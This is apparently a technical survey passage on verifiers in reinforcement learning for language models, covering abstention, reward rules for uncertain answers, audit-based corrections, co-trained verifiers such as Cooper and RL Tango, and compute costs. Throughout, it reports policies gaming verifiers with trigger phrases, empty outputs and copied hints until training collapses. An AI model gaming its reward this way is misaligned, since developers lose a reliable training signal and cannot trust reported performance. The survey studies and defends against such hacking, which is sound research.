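The designs described so far all give each answer a verdict or a score, even when the verifier has little basis for one. A verifier can instead abstain by returning "unsure". The training system must then either set a reward for such answers or refer them to a slower, more reliable check. Abstention reduces errors among the answers that the verifier still judges, but it does little about wrong answers that the verifier accepts with high confidence.

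### Where an "unsure" verdict comes from

A discriminative verifier can output a probability that the answer is correct, and a developer can have it accept above 0.9, reject below 0.1 and abstain in between. A panel can abstain when its members disagree. A rule-based checker can abstain when it can't parse an answer. A proof-based checker can abstain when it finds no proof, since a failed search doesn't show the answer is wrong. A language model can also be allowed to answer "Abstain". *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) does this with a panel that judges layouts, and the paper's simplest voting rule takes the majority verdict of the members that did not abstain.

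A verifier that abstains on uncertain cases makes fewer errors but also gives fewer verdicts. The error rates of Kohli's nine judges imply that they were unanimous on about a third of the sentence pairs. If the panel had abstained whenever the judges disagreed, its error rate would have fallen from 28% to 9%, but it would have left about two-thirds of the pairs unjudged.

### Why a confidence threshold misses exploitable errors

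Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers when its threshold is 0.5, and four-fifths of these errors score below 0.9. If it abstains on scores between 0.5 and 0.9, its false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1%. This is a large improvement on a fixed test set, but if the remaining errors all contain the same phrase, that phrase can spread during training, as Egashira and colleagues' planted triggers did. In that case, abstaining removes the scattered errors, which mostly slow learning, but leaves the ones that can cause collapse.

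Training also makes the abstention threshold less reliable. A wrong answer earns a reward only if it scores above 0.9, so the policy learns to produce the kinds of wrong answer on which the verifier is least likely to abstain. A developer can check on ordinary answers that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being correct, but that check doesn't cover the answers the policy will write later in training.

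Disagreement between judges also fails as a signal to abstain when the judges share a weakness. General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B all accept "Thought process:" as a correct answer on most AIME questions, so a panel of the three that abstained whenever its members disagreed would still reward the phrase on those questions.

### What an unsure answer earns

If a verifier accepts three rollouts in a group of eight, rejects three and marks two as uncertain, the GRPO advantages depend on how the training system handles the uncertain two.

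| Treatment of the unsure rollouts | Accepted | Unsure | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Dropped from the group | +1.00 | none | −1.00 |
| Reward of 0.5 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Reward of 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Giving abstentions a reward of zero treats them as rejections, so the result is the same as with a stricter verifier. If the two answers the verifier was unsure about are correct but oddly written, training discourages them as strongly as wrong answers.

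Dropping the unsure rollouts avoids that penalty. Suppose the verifier accepts 75% of correct answers and is unsure of 20%, and accepts 1% of wrong answers and is unsure of 10%. Giving unsure answers a reward of zero yields a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so J, the difference between them, is 0.74. Giving them a reward of one raises J to 0.84. If they are dropped, the verifier accepts 75 of every 80 correct answers it judges and 1 of every 90 wrong ones, for a J of about 0.93. Under the random-error model, dropping them is clearly the best choice.

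That calculation leaves out how abstention changes which answers the policy learns from. Training reinforces only the usual forms of answers if the verifier abstains mainly on unusual ones, and it concentrates on easy problems if the verifier abstains mainly on hard ones. The policy can also avoid penalties by giving wrong answers on which the verifier abstains, since these get nothing while a rejected answer gets −1. This incentive exists only in groups with at least one accepted rollout, because otherwise all the remaining rewards are zero and the group has no effect.

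A reward of 0.5 for unsure answers is a neutral compromise in the table, but under standard GRPO it becomes full credit on problems the policy can't solve, where false positives do the most harm. If the verifier rejects six rollouts on such a problem and is unsure about two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the unsure pair an advantage of +1.73, the same as a full reward would have given them.

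Direct evidence on masking rollouts by verifier confidence is limited. Gupta and Joshi list ten families of mitigation, none of which is a verifier that abstains. The nearest case in their survey is the handling of responses cut off by the length limit. Penalizing these responses adds noise, since some would have been correct. Leaving them out of the update (masking) helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

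### A separate verdict for invalid responses

CompassVerifier's third label marks invalid responses, such as those that break off or repeat themselves. It differs from "unsure" because the verifier may assign it with high confidence. Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose models often miss such defects, and they argue that these responses need separate treatment because policies are especially likely to exploit them in training. The collapsed General-Verifier runs support this concern, since the policy earned rewards for unfinished solutions.

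The "invalid" label helps only if the training system assigns it the right reward. If the system drops invalid responses, a policy can escape a penalty by stopping whenever it is about to give a wrong answer. Giving these responses zero reward prevents this. It is sensible to give zero reward when the policy itself stops without an answer, and to consider masking only when the length limit cut the response off. Even then, a policy could learn to run into the limit to avoid a penalty.

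### JURY-RL

The clearest comparison of different rewards comes from *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026; not the xVerify team), which trains without reference answers. The system takes the most common answer among eight rollouts and tries to prove it correct in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. One model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement, a second checks that the translation is faithful, and a third attempts a proof up to 16 times. If any attempt succeeds, the rollouts with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

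If there is no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the proof search may have failed. JURY-RL then uses a fallback called ResZero:

rollouts with the majority answer: reward = −*c*α + *c*α²

other rollouts: reward = α(*z* − average *z*) + *c*α²

Here α is the majority's share of the group, and *c* is 0.01. For each rollout outside the majority, *z* is the share of the other non-majority rollouts that give the same answer. The rewards in a group always sum to zero.

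Suppose four rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20, and the system can't prove 12. The rewards are about −0.003 for 12, +0.086 for 15 and −0.248 for 20. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. Training therefore barely discourages 12, strongly discourages 20 and reinforces 15, which nobody has checked. If seven rollouts agree and one differs, the lone rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a false positive on an unsolved problem.

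The answers that ResZero promotes are usually wrong. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct rollout. ResZero probably helps by keeping the policy from settling on one answer too early. The number of different answers per problem stayed high throughout training with ResZero but soon fell with plain majority voting.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH and varied only the reward for an unproved group. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

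| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| 1 for a randomly chosen answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| 0 for every rollout | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True labels, no proofs needed | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The smallest model averaged 35.40 with ResZero, compared with 35.56 when trained on true labels. The other two models matched or slightly exceeded their scores from training on true labels. With a reward of zero instead, all three models were already within about two points of their true-label scores. Rewarding a random answer was clearly worse.

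The first row casts doubt on the smaller differences. Giving the majority answer a reward of 1 with or without a proof is the same as plain majority voting, so the two should produce similar models. Yet plain majority voting averaged 32.64, 30.92 and 41.42, and its average for Qwen2.5-7B was 7.3 points higher than the first row's. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the harm from rewarding an unproved majority, but plain majority voting also does that, so the gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. ResZero's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over giving a reward of zero is therefore hard to trust without repeated training runs.

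The proof check also makes more mistakes than one might expect of formal proof, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and the translation into that statement can be wrong. On the training problems, the system had 84.5% precision and 88.0% recall, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a language-model judge. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the majority answer was correct in 50.9% of groups at the start and 67.9% by checkpoint 400, while the system proved 53.0% and 70.7% of majority answers. If precision stayed at 84.5%, the system "proved" about 17% of wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at checkpoint 400. The rise could mean that the problems still unsolved are the ones the system translates badly, or that the policy is drifting towards wrong answers that pass the check.

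Abstention was also uneven across subjects. The translation step produced a usable formal statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems, so the hardest problems would rely on the fallback most often.

### Soft weights and hard filters

A weak verdict can also count as partial evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao et al., 2026) applies this to test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on unlabelled test questions and treats the policy's majority answer as correct. A language model writes a short program to check each rollout, and a code interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as several votes in the majority vote.

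Suppose four rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20, and the tool wrongly confirms only the 20. If a confirmed rollout counts as three votes, 12 still wins by four votes to three. A hard filter, which keeps only confirmed rollouts, would make 20 the label for the whole group. If the tool instead confirms two of the 15s, 15 gets seven votes and wins.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the tool's precision was 25% to 39%, so most of the rollouts it confirmed were wrong. Soft weights still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while hard filtering with the same tool made results worse. A confirmation with 30% precision is informative if fewer than 30% of all rollouts are correct, and these questions were hard for the policies. On AIME 2024, plain majority voting was wrong 73% of the time.

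The result applies to random or scattered mistakes that other rollouts can outvote. If the policy learned to write wrong answers that the tool always confirmed, the extra weight would help those answers win the vote.

### Referring a sample to estimate the error rate

A stronger check can also estimate a verifier's error rate without deciding individual rewards. Cai and colleagues, for example, use a small language model to check about 10% of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. Suppose the rules accept 600 of 1,000 answers and reject 400. The model checks 40 of the rejected answers and labels six correct, which suggests that about 60 of the 400 were correct. If all 600 accepted answers were correct, the false-negative rate is 60/660, or about 9%.

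Cai and colleagues derive two ways to use such rates. The backward correction needs both error rates and recovers the true reward on average:

corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers then receive 1 on average, and wrong ones 0. The rewards for acceptance and rejection differ by 1/J, where J is 1 minus the two error rates, so individual updates become very noisy when J is small. The system must apply the correction after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it.

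The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, *f*. It weights accepted rollouts by *f* and rejected ones by *f* − 1, so that the updates point in the right direction on average. At a rate of 9%, the weights are +0.09 and −0.91. A correct answer is accepted 91% of the time, so its average weight is zero, while a wrong answer that the rules always reject has an average weight of −0.91. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of correct ones. False positives shrink the correction but don't change its direction, provided they are random.

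Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. It failed when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. It should also fail when the model can exploit a false positive, because every accepted rollout gets the same weight whether it is correct or not.

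### Projected audit correction

Telling tricks from correct answers requires labels for individual accepted answers. Moya and colleagues call each label an audit and use audits to change the direction of the update.

Their method tracks the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and the probability that a response is an accepted error. Let *g* be the direction in the model's parameters that raises acceptance fastest, and *h* the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. Ordinary training follows *g*. Subtracting *h* would reduce the errors, but correct answers depend on the same parameters and may become rarer as well. Moya and colleagues first remove the part of *h* that lies along *g*:

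*v* = *h* − (*g*·*h* / |*g*|²) *g*

They then subtract a multiple of *v* from the update. Since *v* is at right angles to *g*, a small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction makes accepted errors rarer, it makes accepted correct answers more common by the same amount.

The correction must be strong enough to reduce accepted errors. For example, if *g* = (1, 0) and *h* = (0.6, 0.8), then *v* = (0, 0.8). Ordinary training raises accepted errors at a rate of 0.6, and subtracting *v* lowers them at a rate of 0.64. Accepted errors therefore decline only if the multiple of *v* subtracted exceeds 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94.

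The guarantee holds only if the verifier accepts every correct answer, the audits cover all the accepted errors that the policy produces, and the updates follow exact gradients. Partial audits can still work if the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as the rest. Auditing a random fraction of accepted answers and scaling up the errors found gives the right direction on average, though small samples make the estimate noisy. Random selection also reaches errors that a confidence threshold misses. If 5% of accepted answers use a particular trick, 72 random audits have a 98% chance of including at least one of them, however confident the verifier is. If 1% use it, the chance is 52%.

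Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, but the verifier checked only the final pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct final pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint always earned a reward. They first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses per round. The results table shows percentages on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained model.

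| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO alone | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| Projected correction, every accepted answer audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Correction without projection, every accepted answer audited | 99.7 | 98.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers instead of all of them reduced the labels needed per run from 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by two points. The projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without.

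These results show that a modest number of true labels can reverse severe reward hacking in a small task, but not that this method is the best use of those labels. The comparison lacks a run that gives zero reward whenever an audit finds that an accepted answer is wrong. If every accepted answer were audited and the verifier had no false negatives, that rule would make the reward perfectly accurate. The test also had exact labels and one known trick, and the starting policy already solved almost a third of the problems. Rule-based checkers in mathematics reject many correct answers, so the method fits lenient model-based verifiers better.

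### How often to consult an oracle

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler form of referral, in which the oracle replaced the faulty checker on a fixed schedule. Gupta and Joshi report that when the oracle was used every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

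The difference fits how the two failures develop. In a plateau, the faulty checker barely changes the policy any more, but the oracle still separates right answers from wrong ones on its occasional steps, so learning continues slowly. In a run heading for collapse, each faulty step makes the policy worse. Once the policy gives no correct answers, the oracle rejects every rollout in the group and provides no signal either. When the oracle is used every second step, the trick earns its false reward half the time, the same rate at which the policy stopped exploiting "python" in the separate experiment.

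Choosing carefully which cases to refer may reduce how many need the stronger check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of training without reference answers in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random. A system that refers only uncertain cases would miss exploitable errors, which are among the answers that the verifier accepts confidently.

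## Retraining the verifier while the policy learns

A developer can keep training the verifier during the run so that it adapts as the policy's answers change. The hard part is getting correct labels for the new answers, because the verifier is most likely to misjudge those.

### Why a fixed verifier becomes less accurate

A verifier's measured accuracy applies to answers like those in its test set. Training moves the policy away from those answers, partly because the policy improves and partly because it learns to produce answers the verifier wrongly accepts. A fixed verifier can therefore become less accurate during the run.

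Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one. That measurement didn't involve reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that verifiers with reference answers also get worse as the model they check gets stronger.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how a verifier's errors changed during training. The verifier gives credit for each item on a checklist, and a panel of stronger models supplies reference verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on medical questions, about 39% of newly credited items were wrong at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training. The same happened with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report no such rise with a stronger verifier, so a better fixed verifier may sometimes make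 retraining unnecessary.

The damage can also appear late. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a policy on a fine-tuned judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The policy's rating on the paper's measure of true quality reached 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained on the untuned version of the judge scored 542 at that step. Fine-tuned judges that answered directly kept their advantage throughout.

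### How Cooper works

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the verifier at every step of reinforcement learning. The verifier, VerifyRM, is a discriminative model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input.

To build its first training set, the team collected 65,087 solutions from 11 language models. It graded each one with Hugging Face's rule-based checker, Math-Verify, and with the language model Qwen3-4B, then kept the 58,738 solutions for which the two grades matched. The discarded solutions included 5,883 that Math-Verify rejected and Qwen3-4B accepted, so VerifyRM probably trained on few correct answers in unusual forms.

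VerifyRM scored 89.42% on the mathematics part of Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, compared with 84.38% for the best xVerify model tested and 79.93% for Math-Verify. Qwen3-4B, which had helped label the training data, scored 94.17%.

Each step of Cooper then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts for each problem.
2. VerifyRM scores each rollout, and a sigmoid function turns the score into a reward between 0 and 1. GRPO uses these rewards to update the policy.
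3. For each problem, Cooper picks at random one rollout that Math-Verify accepts. An assistant model rewrites it as a plausible solution with a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify accepts the rewrite.
4. An update to VerifyRM widens the gap between its scores for the original and the rewrite.

The update minimizes a pairwise loss:

loss = −ln σ(*s*₊ − *s*₋), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

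Here *s*₊ is the accepted rollout's score and *s*₋ is the rewrite's score. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.02 when the accepted rollout scores 4 higher, so pairs that VerifyRM already separates well have little effect. Cooper skips the verifier's update for any problem that yields no valid pair.

### Cooper's results

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 DeepMath problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores. It uses recalculated untrained and frozen-VerifyRM averages for Qwen, because the paper's printed averages, 54.93 and 38.91, do not match the five scores listed beside them.

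| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.57 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| VerifyRM, frozen | 29.17 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

Training with the frozen verifier made both policies much worse than they were before training. In the Qwen run, accuracy on MATH500 collapsed at around step 120 while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. Cooper's reward stayed near 0.5 and its accuracy kept rising. Cooper beat the frozen verifier by 29 points with Qwen and 18 with Llama, and these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

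Before it collapsed, the frozen run had reached about 58% on MATH500, roughly equal to Cooper's final 58.05%. A developer who saved the policy before the collapse would have done about as well on that benchmark without retraining the verifier. Retraining kept the run stable, but there is little sign that it helped the policy learn more.

The reported gain of 0.54 points is Cooper's lead over Math-Verify on the Qwen model. Hong and colleagues report one training run per method, with no error bars. They averaged eight attempts at each test problem, which reduces noise in the test but does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

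Half of the 0.54-point gain comes from one benchmark, Math Odyssey, where Cooper led by 1.34 points. The paper suggests that retraining helps more on complex problems, but with Llama, Cooper was very slightly behind on the same benchmark. The team also ran a version of Cooper that rounded each reward to 0 or 1. It scored 57.15 on MATH500, 0.90 below ordinary Cooper and 0.40 below Math-Verify. The rounding was supposed to matter little, but it moved the score by more than Cooper's 0.50-point lead over Math-Verify. Without repeated runs, there is no good reason to think the overall gain exceeds run-to-run variation.

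Two comparisons are missing: a hybrid pipeline with Math-Verify in front of a frozen VerifyRM, and a VerifyRM trained once on degenerate answers. If either would have avoided the collapse, continual retraining was unnecessary here.

### Can altered solutions close the policy's loopholes?

Cooper makes its wrong examples by rewriting correct solutions, so VerifyRM never trains on the wrong answers that the policy has learned will fool it. The rewrites would never include a single bracket, a blank answer or a page of gibberish, because Cooper instructs the assistant to write a full-length solution that looks plausible.

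The rewrites could still help indirectly. Suppose VerifyRM adds 2 to the score when the answer matches the reference and 3 when the solution contains a certain phrase. A wrong answer with the phrase then outscores a correct answer without it, 3 to 2. If the accepted rollout and its rewrite both contain the phrase, they differ only in the final answer, so the update raises the score for a match and leaves the score for the phrase unchanged. Once a match adds 5, a correct answer without the phrase outscores a wrong answer with it.

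This protection fails on problems where every rollout is wrong, which is where false positives do the most harm. The phrase is still worth 3 there, and GRPO reinforces whichever wrong answers contain it. Cooper also doesn't update the verifier on these problems, because it has no accepted rollout to rewrite.

The update can even strengthen a trick. If the accepted rollout contains the phrase and the rewrite doesn't, the phrase helps distinguish them, and VerifyRM learns to reward it more. This could easily happen because the instructions also require the assistant to leave out irrelevant content.

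VerifyRM is a neural network and doesn't just add two numbers, so the example can't predict what happened in the real run. Cooper did avoid the collapse, possibly because the verifier learned to compare final answers more carefully. Another possible reason is that a changing verifier makes any particular trick less reliable, so the policy is less likely to settle on it. The run may also have been too short to expose a slower failure. If the reported batch size of 512 counts problems, the run lasted about 195 steps, only 75 or so beyond the point where the frozen run collapsed.

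VerifyRM's score on VerifyBench stayed close to 89.7% throughout, and the frozen version failed despite having almost the same accuracy, so the score doesn't answer the question. Hong and colleagues did not try other sources of wrong examples or measure VerifyRM's false positives on the policy's rollouts.

An alternative is to retrain VerifyRM on rollouts that it scores highly and the rules reject, but a more reliable judge would have to check them first. Many of these rollouts would be exploits, but others would be correct answers in unusual forms, and training on those rejections would teach VerifyRM to copy the rules' mistakes. On VerifyBench, 204 of the 738 answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct.

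### PRIME and RL Tango

Two other systems update a learned verifier during training, but both use it to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced PRIME in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model can learn to score individual steps from labels on final answers alone. The reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is proportional to:

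ln(probability under the process model / probability under a reference model)

If the process model gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. Training on answer labels makes this ratio, taken over a whole solution, higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how, at each iteration, the process model scores the current rollouts and trains on their outcome labels. Gupta and Joshi report that in PRIME, a process model trained beforehand and then frozen lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. This is direct evidence of distribution shift, though in a verifier that scores steps without a reference answer.

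*RL Tango* (2025) trains a generative verifier by reinforcement learning. The verifier reads the question and the solution, judges each step and gives a final verdict. It earns a reward when that verdict matches a rule-based check of the answer, plus a smaller reward for following the required format. Each approved step adds 1/*K* to the policy's reward, where *K* is the number of steps, and each rejected step subtracts the same amount. The verifier gets one update for every three policy updates.

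Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything. RL Tango prevents this by weighting correct and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so the rarer kind counts more. If 10 of 100 solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

With GRPO, RL Tango raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks to 46.1, compared with 37.0 for rule-based rewards alone. But this is weak evidence about reward hacking, because the policy always received the rule-based reward as well. Partly to limit hacking, the verifier's step rewards decayed from 10% of the combined advantage to 0.1%, so by the end of training a policy would have gained very little from exploiting the verifier's errors. In Cooper, by contrast, the learned verifier supplies the whole reward.

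RL Tango tested a frozen verifier on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With the frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended with lower accuracy than a policy trained without a verifier. The policy did best when the verifier also learned. Because the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its initial inaccuracy from the effect of not updating it. To isolate the value of keeping the verifier up to date, researchers would have to train it well on the initial policy's solutions before freezing it.

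The RL Tango paper also argues that because a generative verifier's verdicts vary from sample to sample, it resists hacking better than PRIME's verifier does. But Huang and colleagues found that among verifiers that compare answers with a reference, generative ones were much easier to fool. Random variation makes the reward noisier, but training still reinforces a trick that raises the reward on average.

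### How retraining can fail

Retraining can repeat a verifier's mistakes if the verifier supplies its own labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has a reward model sort the policy's responses into good and bad, discard the ambiguous ones and train on the rest. This improved the reward model's scores on fixed benchmarks, but if the model confidently classifies an exploit as good, the exploit becomes a good example in the next round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found only limited gains from retraining on a reward model's own labels. *RLAnything* (2026) instead rewards its reward model for agreeing with a quality signal between −1 and 1 for each step, so the method is only as reliable as that signal. If the signal is 0.6, the reward model receives 0.6 for approving the step and −0.6 for rejecting it.

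Updating a scorer without new information may only delay the failure. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward based on the model's confidence in its own answers. The policy exploited this reward by about step 100 when the scorer was frozen. Training stayed stable for 150 steps when the scorer changed along with the policy, but longer runs in other studies collapsed.

Correct labels may not be enough either. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study reward models retrained on the policy's own responses. Ordinary training considers only the reward a response earns now. Each response also becomes training data and changes the rewards that later responses will earn. The theory adds this second effect to the objective. In a simplified form, with a squared-error loss:

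adjusted reward = model's score − *γ* × (model's score − true score) × sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how strongly training on a response changes the model's score for it, and *γ* sets the size of the correction. If both equal 1, a wrong answer that the model scores at 0.9 has an adjusted reward of 0, and a correct answer scored at 0.2 has an adjusted reward of 1. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers before retraining has lowered their scores.

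Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the policy chose a point in ten dimensions and a small neural network learned to predict its value. Even with exact labels and frequent retraining, the ordinary policy approached the best point and then drifted away. With the correction, it reached the best point. The drift was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true values, and a larger network could reduce it substantially. Methods that retrain only a verifier's last layer may be vulnerable for the same reason.

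The exact correction needs the true score, so the team also tested an estimate based on how much the model's score changed in the latest retraining. A score that has just fallen suggests that the earlier score was too high. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with each version and compared the results with ordinary retraining on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the exact correction won 63% of comparisons, and the one trained with the estimate won 55%. Another language model stood in for human preferences. The team describes these experiments as a proof of concept, and the method is untested in RLVR.

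A retrained verifier may also forget old tricks. In the simulation, the reward model trained on the 50 most recent examples and received five new ones per round, so each example dropped out after ten rounds. A verifier retrained this way could learn to reject a trick, forget it once the policy stopped using it, and later accept it again, which would let the policy alternate between old tricks. None of the co-training experiments described here reports such a cycle, but they were not designed to look for one. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a safeguard in which each reward update covers responses from all past policies. Similarly, a verifier's training set could keep every known exploit, though this would not cover exploits that nobody has found.

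Retraining can also shift the scale of the reward. Cooper's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 4 to both leaves the loss unchanged. Scores of 2 and −2 give rewards of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 6 and 2 give 0.998 and 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, the verifier would reject the second answer before the shift and accept it afterwards. GRPO limits the effect by comparing rollouts that the same version of the verifier scored. Rewards from different steps are harder to compare, and stored rollouts need new scores. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics method, PEBBLE, that rescores its stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

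### Updates at every step or periodic retraining

Cooper and PRIME update the verifier at every step, and RL Tango updates it after every third policy step. Labels must be quick and easy to produce at this pace, so all three rely on automatic checks of the final answer. The verifier can adapt before a new way of fooling it becomes common, but it can't learn to correct a mistake that the automatic check also makes.

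In periodic retraining, the developer would pause the run at intervals, audit a sample of the rollouts the verifier had accepted, and add the labelled errors to the verifier's training set. The developer would then retrain the verifier, test it on all the exploits found so far, and resume the run. Pausing lets the developer get more reliable labels, from people or a much stronger model, and reject a bad verifier update before the policy trains on it. Moya and colleagues used their audits to correct the policy's updates and left the verifier fixed.

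Periodic retraining on audited rollouts appears to be untested in RLVR. The main practical question is how often to audit and retrain. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps. In Li, Wu and Liu's collapsed runs on MATH, most policies had settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. An audit every 500 steps would have come too late in all these cases. The random audit described earlier checks 72 accepted answers, so repeating it every 50 steps would take 720 labels over a 500-step run. A trick that appeared just after one audit could still spread before the next.

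A direct comparison would train the same policy separately against three verifiers: one frozen, one updated at every step, and one retrained periodically on audited rollouts. It would need trusted verdicts on every rollout to show when each verifier began to fail. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has a suitable setup, in which a program scores every rollout exactly while a 4-billion-parameter policy trains on one of seven deliberately damaged verifiers.

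## What each design costs in compute

A rule-based checker runs on CPUs and adds almost no compute to training. A model-based verifier needs training data and labels before the run starts. During the run, it takes up GPU memory, and the policy has to wait for its results.

### A worked example

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter policy writes 1,024 rollouts of 4,000 tokens at each training step, which takes about 5.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. This is an illustration, not a measurement. The operations that a verifier adds, as a share of that generation cost, are:

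added cost = share of rollouts referred × (verifier's parameters / policy's parameters) × (tokens per judgement / tokens per rollout)

These estimates assume a 7-billion-parameter policy that writes 4,000-token responses, half of which the rules reject. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checks only the final answers of the rejected responses, processing 800 tokens per judgement including its instructions and verdict, adds 0.5 × (1.5/7) × (800/4,000), or about 2%, to the compute used to generate the responses. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that reads every full response and writes 500 tokens adds 4,500/4,000, or 112.5%.

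The second verifier uses about 52 times as much compute as the first. Its size accounts for a factor of 4.7, its longer judgements for 5.6, and judging every rollout for 2. A developer can change each of these separately. If the large verifier received only final answers and still wrote its 500 tokens, it would process 1,300 tokens per judgement and add about 33%, or 16% if it judged only the rejected half. Sending the small verifier a random tenth of the rejections, as Cai and colleagues do to estimate error rates, would add 0.2%.

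These percentages are relative to the compute used for generation alone, but a training step also includes the policy's update. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it. The small verifier therefore adds about 0.5% to the combined compute of generation and update, and the large one adds 28%.

### Measured training time

Two of the hybrid pipelines have measured times. Huang and colleagues report 25.7% more training time for theirs, and Xu and colleagues report 6% more time per step for TinyV. In both, the second stage is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judges the extracted final answer only when the rules reject it. By operation count, both should be near the low end of the compute range in the worked example.

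The most visible difference between the verifiers is how much they write. TinyV gives a one-word verdict, while Huang and colleagues' verifier reasons first. In their paper, a sample judgement on whether 45° equals π/4 runs to nearly 200 words. They limit rollouts to 8,192 tokens in training but don't report the average length of a judgement, so an exact operation count isn't possible.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of output length more directly with TinyV-Think, a version that writes an analysis before its verdict. Training took 53.73 hours with TinyV-Think and 18.71 hours with TinyV, and the trained policies performed about equally well. If those hours cover the full run of about 470 steps, each step took 413 seconds with TinyV-Think and 144 with TinyV. At an overhead of 6%, TinyV adds about 8 seconds to a step that uses rules alone, and TinyV-Think adds about 277.

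Running time is not proportional to the number of operations, partly because a model reads tokens much faster than it writes them. A GPU can process thousands of input tokens together, but it must produce output tokens one after another and load the model's weights from memory each time. In the worked example, writing accounts for only 11% of the large verifier's operations but probably for most of its running time. The policy update also has to wait for the last verdict, so a few very long judgements can delay the whole batch.

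Limited GPU memory adds further delays. At two bytes per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier takes up 3 GB, a 7-billion-parameter one 14 GB and a 72-billion-parameter one 144 GB, which is more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold. Huang and colleagues ran the verifier on the same GPUs as the policy and moved it out of GPU memory when it was idle. This saves space, but the two models have to take turns. Putting the verifier on its own GPUs shortens the wait but requires more GPUs, which may sit idle while the policy generates.

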